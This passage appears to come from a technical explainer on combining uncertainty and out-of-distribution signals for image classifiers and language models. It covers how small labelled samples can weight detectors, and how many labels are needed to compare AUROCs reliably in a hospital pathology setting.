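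For images, they combined the Mahalanobis distance with three signals from an ensemble. Over nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the combination averaged an AUROC of 0.874, and the four signals alone averaged 0.872, 0.848, 0.837 and 0.661. The combination was never more than 0.009 behind the best of the four. The signal with the best average was just as steady, never trailing by more than 0.007, so the combination mainly helps a team that doesn't know which signal is best. For detecting errors, the combination was slightly worse than the best single signal, at 0.880 compared with 0.882.

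The results for language models were more mixed. Kotelevskii and colleagues measured how much rejecting uncertain answers improved the quality of the remaining ones, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect order. On German-to-English translation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combination scored 0.613 and the plain probability of the answer scored 0.469. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the plain probability scored higher, with 0.516 against 0.481 for the combination. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the combination scored highest at 0.594, and the next best signal scored 0.584.

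Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use labels, but only for prompts that the model answers correctly. They collect 1,000 such prompts and compute four signals for each, including semantic entropy. For a new prompt, they compute a p-value for each signal, roughly the share of the collected prompts that look at least as suspicious on that signal. They flag the prompt if any p-value is low enough, using thresholds adjusted for the number of signals.

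This combination had the best AUROC in six of eight pairs of model and dataset. In the other two, both with Mistral-7B, a single signal did better. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, however, the combination caught the most errors in only three pairs. It was still a safer choice than lexical similarity, which counts shared wording between answers. Lexical similarity caught the most errors of any method with two of the models on one set of questions, but the fewest with every model on another set.

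### What a small labelled sample can repair

Labels can reveal that a signal ranks inputs in the wrong order more often than not, which is hard to detect without them. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) gives an example with CLIP. MCM had an AUROC of 97.7% when the familiar images were ImageNet photographs and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of plants from iNaturalist. On slides of bowel tissue, with five familiar tissue types and three unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was 31.2%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Mahalanobis fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%.

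Their remedy is to measure each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample from the new setting and to give the detector the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

An AUROC of 0.80 gives a weight of 0.6, an AUROC of 0.55 gives 0.1, and anything at or below chance gives 0. The combined signal is the weighted average of the detectors' scores after they are converted to a common scale.

The full system also uses three language-model agents. One chooses up to three detectors to run on each image, another summarises the results, and the third manages the weights and records past mistakes. The table compares the system with simpler rules on the tissue slides.

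| Rule | AUROC (%) | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine detectors, equal weights | 68.6 | 9 |
| All nine detectors, weighted | 78.7 | 9 |
| Random choice of detectors, weighted | 76.6 | 2.3 |
| Full system with agents | 76.3 | 2.6 |
| Best single detector | 79.9 | 1 |

The weights add 10 points when all nine detectors run. Choosing detectors at random does as well as letting the agents choose them, so the improvement comes from the weights, as Wisell and Sekeh conclude.

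The best single detector beats every combination in the table and takes the least compute to run. A team can't identify it in advance, but the labelled sample used to set the weights also shows which detector scores highest. These controls leave out the obvious alternative of using that detector alone, which would probably do well here because the four best detectors all use distances or densities in feature space and scored within 3 points of one another.

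The full system scored 78.1% with 50 labelled images and 75.7% with 250. Its lowest score was 72.0%, with 200. More labels did not help, probably because the gaps between good and bad detectors were so large. With 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar images, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08. MCM's AUROC of 0.31 is more than two standard errors below chance, so even this small sample would usually show that it does worse than chance.

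The result may not carry over to a real deployment, because the labelled images came from the same three unfamiliar tissue types as the test images, and a real team may have no examples of what it will meet. Weighting also cannot help if every detector fails. On slides of stomach tissue, the best of the nine detectors had an AUROC of 52.1%, and the full system had 51.4%.

### How many labels are enough?

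To choose a signal for failure detection, the hospital needs labels that show whether the classifier was right. Suppose it labels 500 random slides and finds 50 errors, and a signal has an AUROC of 0.80 on them. With m errors, n correct outputs and an AUROC of A, a standard approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

Here the variance is (0.16 + 1.31 + 31.93) / 22,500 = 0.0015, so the standard error is about 0.04 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. The formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of the signal's values, so the team should check the result with a bootstrap once it has the labels.

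The standard error depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of correct outputs. Doubling the correct outputs from 450 to 900 would barely change it, while doubling the errors from 50 to 100 would reduce it to 0.028.

As in the paired tests described earlier, comparing two signals on the same slides is more precise than testing each on its own sample, because much of the random error is shared and cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated samples, and both have the same standard error, the gap has a standard error of

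SE · √(2(1 − r))

For separate samples, r is 0. The next table assumes that r is 0.8 for the same slides, that both AUROCs are near 0.80, and that the classifier is wrong on 10% of slides. The last two columns show the smallest true gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Labelled slides | Errors | Standard error of one AUROC | Detectable gap, separate samples | Detectable gap, same slides |
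|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On ViT-B/16 in Shin and Kim's tests, MSP scored 8 points higher than energy and 36 points higher than KNN. The hospital could probably detect gaps that large with 500 slides, but even with 10,000 it could not reliably detect CANARY's lead over MSP, which was at most 0.9 points.

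Failing to detect a small gap usually does little harm, though. Suppose the team picks whichever of two signals scores higher on its sample. If the true gap is δ and the measured gap has standard error s, the average regret is δ · Φ(−δ/s), the loss from a wrong choice times its probability. This is never more than about 0.17s, because large gaps rarely lead to a wrong choice and a wrong choice loses little when the gap is small. With 50 errors and the same slides for both signals, s is about 0.024, so the average regret is at most about 0.004. Signals of different kinds, such as MSP and Mahalanobis, may be less correlated. With r at 0.3, the limit would be about 0.008.

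Testing many candidates also makes the winner's score too high on the sample used to select it. If ten signals all have a true AUROC of 0.80, the best of them will score about 0.83 on average with 50 errors and the correlation above. The team therefore needs fresh labels to estimate how well the chosen signal will perform. For the same reason, the team should start with a few candidates of different kinds rather than every detector in a software library.

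### When errors are rare

If the classifier is wrong on 1% of slides, 500 labelled slides will contain about five errors, and the team would need to label about 5,000 to find 50. It can avoid much of this work by labelling only the slides on which the candidate signals disagree. Suppose two signals each release 800 of 1,000 slides, as follows.

| | Signal B releases | Signal B withholds |
|---|---|---|
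| Signal A releases | 720 | 80 |
| Signal A withholds | 80 | 120 |

Any error among the 720 slides that both signals release counts equally against both, and neither releases the 120 in the last cell. The difference in released errors therefore depends only on the other 160 slides. By labelling those 160, the team learns exactly which signal released fewer errors in this batch. The result could still differ by chance in the next batch, especially if the 160 slides contain few errors.

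This shortcut compares the signals but does not give the error rate among released slides. To estimate that rate, the team must also label a random sample of those slides. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time.

The pathologists also label slides in their daily work, but only those that the current signal withheld. These labels can't be used to find the confident errors among the slides it released. Comparing signals on these labels would also be misleading, because it would leave out most of the slides that another signal might have withheld instead.

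### When the data shift again

A labelled sample shows how signals performed when the team collected it. Wisell and Sekeh took their calibration and test images from the same setting, so their results do not show how long the weights remain useful after the setting changes.

A hospital that labels only a small routine sample will detect a change slowly. Suppose it labels 100 random slides a month and finds about 10 errors, and the signal's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.70. In one month's data, that drop is only about one standard error. After five months it would be about 2.3 standard errors, but by then the hospital would have released many slides using the weakened signal.

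It is better to label a larger batch as soon as a known change occurs, such as a new scanner, a new stain or a retrained classifier. Unlabelled data can help the team notice other changes. For example, if the share of slides below the threshold jumps from 20% to 35%, something has probably changed, although this does not show which signal is now best. The team should also store the data needed to compute every serious candidate signal, such as each slide's logits and features, so that it can test them all on one new batch of labels. If a rival signal's lead on that batch could be due to chance, there is little reason to switch.
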